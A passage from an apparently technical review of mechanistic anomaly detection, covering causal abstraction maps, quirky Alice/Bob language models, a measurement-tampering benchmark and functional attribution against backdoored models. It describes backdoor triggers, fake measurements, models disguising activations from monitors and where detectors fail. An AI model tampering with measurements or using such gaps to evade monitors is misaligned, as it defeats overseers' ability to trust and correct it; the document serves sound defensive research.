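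They reduced the problem by training the alignment to keep altered states close to natural ones. In an artificial task, this cut a measure of the distance between altered and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007 with almost no change in accuracy. They caution that a smaller distance does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. This is because, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) explains, a swap along one direction never moves the state further than replacing it entirely would. In the small network of Makelov and colleagues, the misleading swap moves the state only half as far as a full replacement.

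Checks on the overall size of a change can therefore miss a large deviation along a single direction. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that interventions on the language model Gemma 3 changed the length of the activation vectors by at most about 10 per cent and hardly changed their direction. This makes general disruption an unlikely explanation for the results. But suppose a vector has length 100 and activations usually vary by only 0.01 along some direction. Moving the vector by 0.5 along that direction is 50 times the usual variation, yet it leaves the cosine similarity with the original vector above 0.9999.

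*reward-lens* (2026), a software library, uses the Mahalanobis distance instead, which gives more weight to low-variance directions. It flags an altered state as suspect if it is far from normal and the swap has a large effect. An anomalous input could meet the same two conditions without any intervention, so this rule alone cannot distinguish an artefact of the test from a real anomaly. Evaluating such checks requires cases with a known answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) creates them by giving a pretrained model extra pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts, so the experimenters know which interventions activate them.

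### Testing a single suspect input

A test that uses only trusted inputs may never activate the anomalous pathway. In the three-number network, b stays between 0 and 1 on trusted inputs, so swapping its value between them would never activate the extra term. Swapping values in an earlier layer might activate it. Suppose b is the sum of two earlier values that are never both high on a trusted input. Taking each from a different input could push b to 2 and raise the score by 1. The engineer would learn that a hidden pathway exists, but not whether any real input uses it.

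An average over many swaps can also hide a rare failure, just as a mean consistency error can. Looking at the worst result instead helps only if the sample includes an anomalous input. If one input in 10,000 is anomalous, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37 per cent chance of including none.

The engineer could instead test the suspect input directly, since all three methods can judge an abstract model on one input. A version based on causal scrubbing might work like this:

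1. Run the network on the suspect input and record the abstract variables and the output.
2. Find a trusted input with the same abstract variables.
3. Replace a random half of the discarded components with their values from the trusted input, keep everything else, and rerun the later layers.
4. Repeat with other random halves and other trusted inputs, and record the largest change in the output.
5. Do the same with trusted inputs in place of the suspect one, to learn how large a change is normal.

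Suppose the suspect input has a = 5 and b = c = 3, and a trusted input has a = 5, b = 0.4 and c = 0.2. Replacing both b and c in the suspect input with the trusted values leaves the score at 5, so replacing all the discarded components together would reveal nothing. Replacing only b gives 3, and replacing only c gives 7. If each component is replaced independently with probability one half, a trial replaces exactly one of them half the time, and the chance that ten trials all fail to do so is about one in a thousand. Swapping b, c or both between two trusted inputs with a = 5 doesn't change the score.

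In the vault example, the swap has to happen before the network combines "the diamond is gone" and "there is a screen" into a predicted image. Replacing only the information about the screen would then make the network predict an empty pedestal. The test can't detect this if the abstraction starts after that point, and it also misses any effect on an output that nobody measures.

A large change would show that the output is more sensitive on this input than on trusted inputs to something the abstract model leaves out. It wouldn't prove tampering, because the network that corrects for a bright lamp would give the same numbers. The swap may also have activated a pathway that the suspect input did not use. Smaller replacements reduce that risk but are more likely to miss a mechanism with several redundant copies, as in the example with five components.

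A small change in the score would rule out only the dependencies that the swaps could separate. Suppose the network stores b and c along two directions, each spread over thousands of activations. Replacing a random half of the activations then moves both b and c about halfway to their trusted values, to roughly 1.7 and 1.6. Their influences still nearly cancel, so the score changes by about 0.1 instead of 2. To separate them, the engineer needs an alignment map, an invertible change of coordinates that specifies where the network stores each variable. The engineer can train one, but a sufficiently flexible map can make almost any abstract model appear to fit.

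## Does a more powerful abstraction map help or hurt?

A more powerful map can find variables that a simpler one misses, but it can also find variables that the network does not use. In an interchange test, the engineer swaps values in the alignment map's coordinates and then converts the result back into activations. A detector's abstraction map can also change coordinates but then keep only a few of them.

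The simplest alignment map leaves the activations unchanged, so each abstract variable must correspond to particular neurons. A linear map, usually a rotation, lets a variable lie along any direction. A non-linear map allows almost any arrangement, as long as the map is reversible.

Some networks do store variables non-linearly. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. A vector's direction encoded a symbol, and its size encoded the symbol's position in the sequence. Vectors for the same symbol at two positions therefore lay along a single line, and no rotation could separate them. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such variable in a pretrained large language model at the time.

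Another of their examples shows how a non-linear map can mislead. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Suppose a circuit instead stores d₁, whether the first pair matches, and d₂, the final answer, which it computes from all four objects in one step. Its output copies d₂, so d₁ has no effect on it.

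We can define b₂ as "yes" when d₁ and d₂ are equal, which makes b₂ equivalent to whether the second pair matches. The change of coordinates is reversible, because d₁ and b₂ together determine d₂. If both pairs match, all three variables are "yes". If an engineer then changes d₁ to "no" and keeps b₂ at "yes", converting back sets d₂ to "no", and the circuit outputs "no". The obvious algorithm gives the same output, so the circuit passes the test even though the map did the final comparison and the circuit only copied the result.

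### The theorem

Sutter and colleagues proved that a suitable map can do this for almost any network. Their Theorem 1 makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an infinite one, as with all strings of text.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer, and that answer wins outright instead of tying.
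- The network has room for the algorithm, with a neuron for each abstract variable in the right order and at least one spare neuron in every layer.
- The network gives the correct answer on every input.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task is an abstraction of the network. For each algorithm, some alignment map makes it and the network agree on every interchange intervention, including those that swap several variables at once and those that take their values from runs where variables were already swapped.

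The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues also proved that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second assumption with probability 1, if its numbers are infinitely precise. The third can fail for language models with very large vocabularies, although the researchers cite evidence that such models can still produce every word in practice.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. At each layer, the map gives every internal state new coordinates, any one of which identifies the whole state. For example, if two inputs produce the states s₁ and s₂, the map could send s₁ to (0.1, 0.1) and s₂ to (0.2, 0.2). There are enough real numbers to do this for any list of states. Because no layer loses information, a single coordinate is enough to determine the value that the algorithm's variable should have.

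Swapping the first coordinate from s₂ into s₁ gives (0.2, 0.1), which no input produces. The two serial numbers determine what the algorithm would output after the same swap, say "Mary". By the third assumption, some internal state makes the network answer "Mary". All states close enough to it do too, because a small change to the state does not change the answer when "Mary" clearly scores highest. There are more of these states than the list can use, so the map can assign an unused one to (0.2, 0.1). Doing the same for every other combination makes the network's output match the algorithm's after every swap.

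Such a map has to contain the algorithm's answers and detailed information about the network. Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting, and they stress that the theorem proves only that the map exists. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs.

### What the trained maps could fit

To see what happens in practice, they trained maps of each type. The non-linear maps were reversible residual networks, which are designed so that every step is easy to undo. The first experiment used a three-layer network trained on the task with two pairs, where each object was a list of four numbers. The theorem does not strictly cover this network, because its inputs vary continuously and so cannot be listed.

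Interchange intervention accuracy was generally lowest with no change of coordinates. With linear maps, it fell sharply at the third layer for two of the three algorithms tested, which seemed to show where the network stored the comparisons. With non-linear maps, it was close to perfect at every layer for those two algorithms, so it no longer seemed to show where the comparisons were stored.

The most complex map also achieved over 80 per cent accuracy on untrained networks with random weights. As training went on, simpler maps gradually caught up.

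The third algorithm copied the first object into an abstract variable and then computed the answer directly. Its accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every map tested, so a non-linear map does not automatically fit every algorithm. Further experiments suggested that the information was present but that the reversible network was too small to extract it.

The second experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their task was to work out who receives something, the same task Makelov and colleagues used for GPT-2. The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded the order of the names.

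Only the two larger models tested, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet the non-linear map aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. It also aligned the algorithm with the trained models of 31 million and 70 million parameters, which could not do the task. These alignments were less accurate than those with the same models before training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the small models' activations come to point in similar directions late in training, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

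The largest model began to succeed at the task only after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start, so its score did not indicate when the model learned the task. The linear map became nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained.

The trained maps worked on new test sentences as long as the names had appeared in training. When the training and test sentences used different names, test accuracy was low. The maps had apparently learned something about particular names instead of a general variable for their order.

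### More than one algorithm for the same network

Sutter and colleagues report that Méloux and colleagues' *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) had already shown that several algorithms can align with one network, and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it. Sun and Toneva conclude that an engineer cannot identify a unique explanation either by proposing an algorithm and looking for it in the network, or by isolating the important parts and then interpreting them. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement between an abstract model and a network under interventions does not settle where the network represents each abstract variable.

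Sun and Toneva's own method does not require naming an algorithm. They take two models, alter parts of each that don't matter for the task, and check whether each altered model's activations resemble those of its original more than those of the other model. They measure resemblance using only linear transformations. The score is near 1 if the two models' variants cannot be told apart by their activations, and near 0 if they reliably can.

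On the same task of identifying who receives something, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families solve the task with different circuits. But the method compares whole models, so it can't score a single suspicious input. It also relies on linear maps, whose use is the matter in dispute.

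### Should the map be linear?

Sutter and colleagues see some appeal in linear maps because the linear map's accuracy followed the language model's own ability more closely than the non-linear map's did. They admit they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument. But the linear map's accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so the linear map too may have learned part of the task.

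Geiger, Harding and Icard compare the theorem to an old argument in the philosophy of mind. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if implementing a computation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational ones, almost any object implements almost any computation. Most philosophers responded that the mapping must also respect causes and counterfactuals. The theorem suggests that this requirement is still too weak when the mapping can be arbitrarily complex.

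Geiger, Harding and Icard are still inclined to accept the result. They argue that if the goal is only to explain one precisely defined behaviour, any map that passes the tests shows how to control that behaviour through the algorithm's variables, which they think a causal explanation should do. They add that the maps were very hard to find and could not be extracted from networks with several layers. This is difficult to reconcile with the near-perfect scores reported above, although the failures with the third algorithm and with unfamiliar names support part of their claim.

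Their account of representation does not exclude strange maps either. It requires that an internal state carry information about what it represents, that the system use that information, and that the state be capable of being wrong. They argue that the circuit that only copies its answer meets all three conditions for representing the comparison of the first pair, if a complicated intervention is allowed to define the state.

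They would restrict the map when the goal is to predict behaviour on new inputs. A child who uses the obvious algorithm to compare shapes and faces should also be able to compare arrows, provided the child can tell "up" from "down". That prediction fails if the supposed comparison exists only in a map fitted to shapes and faces. Variables that are part of how the system works are more likely to carry over to new inputs, which is one possible reason to prefer linear maps. As evidence, they cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models handled variations on a task, such as prices in a different currency.

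Linear maps can still find false variables, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. They imagine a language model that writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one, then add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. A linear map can link this neuron to the direction that controls the verb, so that the model appears to choose the verb by gender.

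A calculation with made-up numbers shows how. Let n control the verb, with −1 for "is" and +1 for "are", and let the extra neuron g be −1 for a man and +1 for a woman. The map uses g and n − g as its coordinates. For "The man next to the counter", g and n are both −1, so the second coordinate is 0. If we replace g with +1 from a sentence about a woman and keep the second coordinate at 0, n becomes +1 and the model writes "are". (A pure rotation could shift n by at most half the change in g, which here takes it only to 0.)

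Swapping in a value from the same sentence could expose this false rule, because the model would still write "is" after "The woman next to the counter", while the rule predicts "are". But a false rule that correctly predicts the model's ordinary outputs would pass that check. In experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, the usual search method found false variables of this type, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Looking for dormant pathways might not reveal the problem, because the direction that controls the output is active in normal runs, unlike the dormant one in the small network of Makelov and colleagues.

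Penalising a map's complexity is less rigid than requiring the map to be linear. Researchers had the same debate about probes, because a complex probe can memorise the answers. They proposed measuring how much a probe could memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or penalising the length of its description. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers never agreed on a solution. A penalty favours the simpler of two maps that fit equally well, but researchers still have to decide how much extra complexity to accept for a better fit.

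If a map fits an untrained, random network as well as the trained one, the fit is no evidence about what training produced. This is the case for the eight-layer map for Pythia.

### Choosing a map for a detector

None of these papers tests an anomaly detector, so we can only infer the consequences for detection. Those consequences depend on which inputs the engineer uses to fit the map.

Suppose the engineer fits the vault abstraction to 10,000 unlabelled inputs, ten of which involve a screen. A simple map that tracks the diamond produces an error on those ten. If the map is more flexible, training for low error favours merging the diamond with the screen, as in the three-state vault model. The map then fits both trusted and anomalous inputs, so the anomaly no longer produces an error.

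Testing the map on new inputs would not necessarily help. If the map had only memorised the ten cases, it would fail on new screens, and the detector might catch them. But if it had learned to recognise screens in general, it would fit the new ones too, so better generalisation would make the detector worse.

Fitting the map only to trusted inputs avoids training it to accommodate anomalies. But a flexible map might then behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs. The language-model experiment gives a reason to expect this, since the map failed on sentences in which only the names were new. A detector using such a map could flag a new name as readily as tampering.

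A map that is too rigid, on the other hand, can fail to capture a variable that the network does represent. Suppose the network records whether the diamond is present by whether two activations, p and q, have the same sign, and that all four combinations of signs are equally common on trusted inputs. A threshold along any single direction classifies at most three of the four combinations correctly, so a one-variable linear abstraction gets the diamond wrong on at least a quarter of trusted inputs. The engineer has to either drop the variable or tolerate that many mismatches, in which case a mismatch caused by a screen would not stand out.

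A map that multiplies p by q recovers the variable exactly and would expose the screen. The engineer could also keep the map linear by leaving p and q as separate variables and letting the abstract step multiply them. But that step must then be flexible enough to multiply, and if it is fitted to unlabelled anomalies, it could learn to predict them too.

A cautious engineer might therefore start with a linear map fitted only to trusted inputs, and make it more complex only when that reduces the error on trusted inputs with new names, objects or settings. This would detect a map that had memorised its training set, but it wouldn't show whether the map tracks the diamond or the camera image, since a linear map can track either.

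## How well do anomaly detectors work in experiments?

To test a detector, researchers need a model that sometimes reaches its answers in an abnormal way, and they need to know when it does. They do not know this for deployed systems, so most experiments use models deliberately trained to behave differently on certain inputs.

### Quirky language models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, on twelve sets of questions with two possible answers. The models learn to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to follow a consistent wrong rule when it mentions Bob. In the addition questions, Bob accepts a sum only when its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 12 + 14 = 26 and accepts 12 + 14 = 36. When asked whether a city is in the northern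 hemisphere, he says yes if it lies east of Greenwich. This rule gives the right answer for many cities, so a single answer may not reveal that the model is using it.

The trusted set contained only Alice's easy questions (the easiest quarter). The detector then had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's. Supervisors who can check only easy cases would be in the same position.

The detector reduced each run to one number per layer, a linear probe's estimate of whether the statement in the prompt was true. The probes were trained on Alice's easy questions. Mallen and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to the estimates from all layers on trusted inputs, then scored new inputs by their Mahalanobis distance. In effect, this is an abstraction map with a joint distribution over the abstract variables, so it can detect when one layer's estimate doesn't fit with another's. That could well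 happen with Bob, because probes in the middle layers usually kept tracking the truth when the model gave Bob's answer, while those in later layers sometimes followed the output.

The average AUROC over eleven question sets was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The lowest scores came from three sets (capital cities, book authors and science questions) on which the models behaved much the same for Bob as for Alice.

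A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can still miss many anomalies if it must raise few false alarms. If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1 per cent of normal inputs catches half of the anomalies at this AUROC, and about 8 per cent at an AUROC of 0.74.

The experiment also let detectors succeed by recognizing a name, since every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob". EleutherAI, the research group where Mallen did this work, pointed this out in the first of two later updates and made the test harder.

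### More names and more detectors

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used sixteen names for characters who answer like Alice and sixteen for characters who answer like Bob. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts used twelve other names of each type, so an unfamiliar name no longer indicated an anomaly. EleutherAI found that the earlier detector, which relied on the probes' estimates, did significantly worse under these conditions.

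So the group tried other features of the network's internal state, on two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B:

- the raw activations at various layers;
- attributions, which estimate how much the gap between "yes" and "no" would change if one replaced the output of each attention head (one of the units that move information between words) with its average value;
- probe shifts, which estimate how much such replacements would disturb a probe that predicts the model's answer;
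- the latents of a sparse autoencoder;
- the output of a normalising flow, a network that learns a reversible transformation of the activations into a simple distribution.

They scored these features mostly by Mahalanobis distance or by local outlier factor, which compares how isolated an input is with how isolated its nearest neighbours are. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Features and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
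|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attributions, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attributions, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shifts, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Normalising flow, Mahalanobis distance | – | 0.737 |
| Sparse autoencoder, number of latents never active on trusted inputs | – | 0.737 |
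| Activations, quantum entropy (also uses unlabelled test inputs) | 0.936 | 0.791 |

No detector that used only trusted inputs clearly beat the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. On Mistral, a few scored 0.03 or 0.04 higher, but that lead is doubtful. EleutherAI had reported 0.871 for the Mahalanobis detector in its first update, the highest score of any detector of this type. Combining attributions with activations did not help.

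The quantum entropy score did better because it also used the unlabelled test inputs. It gives extra weight to distance along directions in which these inputs vary more than the trusted ones. This provides some information about which directions matter, which the trusted inputs alone cannot provide. The test favoured this method, though, because all the anomalies in a question set came from the same wrong rule. EleutherAI noted that the extra data might not help if each anomaly were of a new type.

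Although the sparse autoencoder compresses the activations, its AUROCs across question sets and layers had a correlation of 0.99 with those from the raw activations. The autoencoder therefore does not seem to have hidden these anomalies, and where detection with it failed, detection with the raw activations generally failed too. The normalising flow also closely matched the raw activations when inputs were scored by Mahalanobis distance, but scoring them by their probability under the flow gave an AUROC of only 0.581.

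### Where the detectors failed

On the five arithmetic question sets, the best detector had an AUROC of at least 0.976 on both models. Results on the other sets were much less consistent.

| Question set | Best AUROC, Mistral 7B | Best AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Is the city's population above a given number? | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | 0.957 | 0.558 |
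| Is the city in the northern hemisphere? | 0.952 | 0.583 |
| Is the review positive or negative? | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| Is this the answer to the science question? | 0.642 | 0.572 |

Some of Llama's figures are low because it had not learned to answer differently for Bob on the hard questions about implication, hemispheres and science, so there was no anomalous behaviour to detect. Llama had learned to answer differently for him on population and reviews, but the detectors still did poorly there.

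Every detector, including quantum entropy, failed on the science questions with both models. Unintentionally, over 99 per cent of the easy statements were true and over 99 per cent of the hard ones were false. A detector fitted to the easy questions could easily flag the shift from true to false statements as the anomaly. However, the population questions had the same flaw in a more extreme form, and detectors did very well on them with Mistral, so the flaw can't fully explain Llama's result.

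Attributions did much better than activations on one set. When Mistral judged whether one sentence implied another, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.513 on activations and 0.957 on attributions. Attributions estimate the effect of an intervention, so this is some evidence that measuring what influences the output can expose an anomaly that activations alone do not. The advantage was not general, since the same attribution detector scored 0.432 on Mistral's review questions, which is worse than guessing.

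EleutherAI reported in its second update that detection worked where the average activations for Alice and Bob were far apart relative to the overall variation. Llama's averages were closer together than Mistral's. This agrees with the earlier calculation that a modest shift can go undetected among thousands of directions. Llama's wrong answers were also less confident than Mistral's, but it still behaved unmistakably differently for Bob. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

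### Measurement tampering

A quirky model follows a wrong rule but does not interfere with any measurement. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a benchmark closer to the vault example. It has four sets of texts, each with several measurements of an outcome and a separate record of whether the outcome really occurred.

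One set consists of short computer programs in which a protector and a robber act on a vault. Three measurements record how shiny the shiniest object in the vault is, how hard the hardest one is, and whether the printed list of contents includes a diamond. A program can remove the diamond and still make all three measurements look good by leaving behind a rock of the same hardness and rewriting the functions that report the shine and the contents. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive. In a real positive, all three measurements look good and the diamond is still in place.

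The method being tested receives 5,000 trusted programs, built from simple actions that never produce a fake positive, and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10 per cent are fake positives. It receives the measurements for all of them but not the true outcomes of the untrusted ones, and it must rank real positives above fake ones. The other three datasets use stories in which an AI must make a profit and may deceive its auditor, texts rewritten according to a list of conditions, and programming solutions that may pass their tests despite being wrong.

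An abstraction that kept only the three measurements would not distinguish real positives from fake ones, just as "diamond on camera" does not distinguish the diamond from the screen. The benchmark therefore tests whether a method can recover that distinction.

Exclusion fine-tuning tries to do this by leaving certain examples out of training. A language model learns to predict each measurement on every input, and it also learns to give an overall verdict on whether all the measurements look good. For the verdict, training leaves out the untrusted inputs on which they all do, because the fake positives are among them. The model then never learns that a successful fake deserves a "yes", and may come to base its verdict on the diamond instead. (One sentence in the paper describes the opposite exclusion, but the formula and the rest of the reasoning fit this one.)

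*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* gives a reason this might work. The measurements may agree for much the same reason on real positives as on trusted inputs, but for a different reason on fake positives. A model that predicts the measurements well might reflect this difference internally. If the model instead simulates the measurements the same way in every case, the method would have little difference to detect.

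Roger and colleagues also trained probes on the activations of a model trained to predict the measurements. They trained one probe to recognise inputs on which the measurements disagree, since disagreement suggests something like tampering. They trained another to separate trusted from untrusted inputs with good measurements, hoping that fake positives would look stranger than real ones.

Four techniques, apparently three types of probe and exclusion fine-tuning, beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. The paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a classifier trained on the true outcomes. On the stories, that classifier was nearly perfect, so the difference was detectable. The probe for disagreement did best among the methods without labels but was far from perfect, and exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. On the programming solutions, the simple baselines beat both the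 probes and exclusion fine-tuning.

Exclusion fine-tuning has worked on at most one of the four sets, the most artificial one. The later detector studies by EleutherAI and by Johnston and colleagues used quirky models instead, so their detectors have not been compared directly with Redwood's techniques.

### Comparing inputs through the network's weights

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) measures how far trusted inputs can account for a model's behaviour on a new input, without summarising activations. It draws on influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how much one training example affects a model's behaviour on another example. Suppose a classifier recognises two pictures of aeroplanes by their wings. Any small change to the weights that detect wings will affect its confidence in both. If it labels a third picture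 "aeroplane" because the picture contains a checkerboard that an attacker trained the network to respond to, its confidence in that label depends on other weights.

The method has four steps:

1. Record the model's own answer on each input, and treat it as the correct one.
2. Take a random walk through nearby settings of the weights, at which the model still does well on trusted data.
3. At each of the 1,000 or 2,000 settings, measure the loss on every input, which is how improbable the model now finds its original answer.
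4. Correlate the new input's losses with those of each trusted input, and average the correlations. A low average raises the alarm.

When the changes to the weights are small, the covariance between the losses on inputs x and z is roughly

g(x)ᵀ Σ g(z)

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and Σ describes how far the random walk moves in each direction. It moves little in directions that strongly affect the trusted loss, and further in "flat" directions that barely affect it. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism has to lie mostly in flat directions, or it would damage ordinary performance and somebody would notice. In a small digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions held 90 per cent of the squared gradient for clean images, and backdoored images needed 1,605. Their approximate condition for successful detection requires a certain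 ratio to exceed 1, and here it was 1.15. They also acknowledge that the derivation assumes a regularity that real networks lack, so it is more an intuition than a proof.

### Results of functional attribution

The main test used image classifiers with backdoors, in 25 combinations of attack and data set, with about 2,500 to 3,200 trusted images each. Defences were rated on how much they reduced the attack's success and how much they lowered ordinary accuracy. A defence that does nothing gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Functional attribution averaged 0.928, or 0.972 when it could compare all the test images with one another. The best of seven other defences averaged 0.833. When attackers had poisoned only 0.1 per cent of the training data, the margin was smaller, 0.63 to 0.59. These ratings use the alarm threshold that gave each detector its best result, which a real defender could not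 identify without labels.

Keenan and colleagues trained two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, to output a hostile phrase when a prompt contained a certain tag. In a harder version, they trained Gemma to do so when a short biography indicated that the user was a software engineer. The random-walk detector used 313 trusted prompts, plus 4,096 ordinary prompts to guide the walk, and the other detectors could use the same data.

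| Model and trigger | Training examples | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, tag | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, tag | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama, tag | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama, tag | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, software engineer | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

These AUROCs are impressive, but the task is easier than it looks because the anomalous output was always the same hostile phrase, and the evaluation left out triggered prompts on which the model failed to produce it. A simple text filter would have scored perfectly. Because the method measures the loss on the model's own output, it may have detected the unusual phrase rather than the unusual mechanism. The image results are better evidence, since the model gives backdoored images ordinary labels.

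Functional attribution perfectly separated Bob from Alice in the quirky addition model, which also gives ordinary outputs ("True" or "False") for both characters. This test used the original two names, kept the difficulty the same, and let the detector see all the test inputs together. Several of Johnston and colleagues' detectors had also scored 1.000 on addition, even with harder questions and unfamiliar names. Testing functional attribution on the review questions, where those detectors failed, would be more informative.

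Models can learn to disguise their activations from monitors. Functional attribution still detected the behaviour of one such model, but nobody in that study trained a model to evade functional attribution itself.

The method is slow. On Gemma it took about 12 seconds per input, compared with about 0.1 seconds for detectors based on activations, and on Llama it took 26 seconds. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using theirs only on the inputs that the first one flags. The method also needs a fairly clean trusted set. When 5 per cent of the trusted set contained the same trigger as the test inputs, the AUROC in one image experiment fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the simple average, and from 0.997 to 0.878 for a version that compares inputs class by class.

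### Does this escape the failure or move it?

The three-number network gives a partial answer. Suppose each term has a weight, so that the new score is

a′ = t·a + u·max(0, b − 1) − v·max(0, c − 1)

with t, u and v all equal to 1. On trusted inputs, u and v make no difference, so the random walk can move them further than t. Let the three weights vary independently, with u and v varying three times as much as t, and let the loss change in proportion to the score. The table, which is an original calculation, gives the correlation between each input and an ordinary trusted input when a = 5.

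| Input | Weights that affect the score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | t | 1 |
| Cancellation, b = c = 3 | t, u and v | 0.51 |
| Small influence, b = 1.02 and c = 0 | t and, very slightly, u | above 0.999 |
| Untracked effect, a payment that leaves the score alone | t | 1 |

Cancellation no longer works, because random changes to u and v do not cancel each other out. This is an improvement, since no score based on the abstract variable a could detect cancellation. But the bright lamp would produce the same 0.51, so the engineer would still have to find out whether the anomaly was harmful.

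The method still misses the small influence. It also misses the payment, because it measures the loss on the answer, which the payment doesn't affect. For an early cause, the result depends on how the earlier layers work. The correlation will fall if they use separate weights to recognise screens, but it may stay high if they simulate the camera with the same weights in both cases. ARC's video predictor with the paperclip goal raises the same difficulty.

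More generally, if the gradient on an anomalous input is a positive multiple of the gradient on a trusted one, small changes to the weights make the two losses rise and fall together, so no choice of Σ can separate them. Functional attribution can therefore detect an anomaly that leaves the abstract variables unchanged, but it can miss one that affects the model's answer through the same weights, in the same proportions, as a trusted input does. Most of the backdoors in these tests evidently did not do this, since the method detected them. It is unknown whether deception learned in ordinary training would, and none of these experiments tests it.

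### The missing experiment

None of the studies reviewed here tests an anomaly built to preserve a known abstraction. The fake positives in Redwood's benchmark come closest, because they are designed to preserve the measurements. But nobody specified an abstraction of the network's internal states, checked that it was consistent on trusted inputs, and confirmed that its variables stayed normal on the fakes. Nobody knows the quirky models' internal algorithms well enough to say which abstractions Bob's answers preserve. When a detector fails on these models, the anomaly may have left the abstract variables unchanged or shifted them too little to stand out.

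An experiment with a network of known structure could separate these explanations:

1. Write a short algorithm with a few variables, such as one for the vault, and build a network that carries it out. The experimenter then knows the correct abstraction map and abstract step, and can confirm that the consistency error is zero on trusted inputs.
2. Add pathways that stay idle on trusted inputs and that produce an early cause, an untracked effect, a cancellation or a small influence on chosen anomalous ones.
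3. Pair each anomalous input with a trusted input whose abstract variables match at every step, and confirm that the consistency error stays within tolerance. Then switch off parts of the added pathway to check that the anomalous input really uses it.
4. Create a second group of anomalies that disturb the activations by the same amount but do change the abstract variables, as b = 3 and c = 0 does in the three-number network. Create a third group of harmless inputs that use an unfamiliar pathway, like the bright lamp.
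5. Fit every detector to trusted inputs only, and compare its results on all three groups.

If the abstract variables match exactly, any score based on them alone must have an AUROC of 0.5 on the matched pairs, which provides a way to check that the pairs were constructed correctly. The difference between the results for the first two groups is more informative, because their activations change by the same amount. If a detector catches the second group but misses the first, it misses the first because the anomaly preserves the abstraction, not because the anomaly is small. The harmless group would show how many false alarms the detector raises for each anomaly it catches.

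The experimenter could then mix the activations with a reversible transformation and have someone who doesn't know the algorithm learn an abstraction map from the trusted inputs. Comparing the learned map with the correct one would show how often training discards the added pathway. To find out how often such anomalies arise on their own, the experimenter could train many small networks on a task that rewards good measurements and count how many of the resulting faked measurements leave the abstract variables unchanged.

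## How fine must an abstraction be to show the differences that matter for safety?

An abstraction can be too coarse or too fine. The coarsest abstraction maps every internal state to the same point, so the detector can't distinguish a tampered input from a normal one and never raises an alarm. The finest abstraction keeps every activation at full precision. Almost no two inputs produce exactly the same activations, so a detector that flags states not reached by any trusted input flags almost every new input.

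False alarms become a problem long before that extreme. Suppose an abstraction has K states, all equally common in normal operation, and the engineer has 10,000 trusted inputs. The chance that a new, normal input reaches a state that none of the trusted inputs reached is (1 − 1/K)^10,000.

| Number of abstract states | Normal inputs in an unfamiliar state |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
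| 100,000 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% |

Twenty yes-or-no variables can produce a million states. A detector can reduce the problem by measuring how far a state is from familiar ones instead of checking whether it is new. But the engineer must then choose a distance measure, and that choice, like the choice of abstraction, determines which differences are small enough to ignore.

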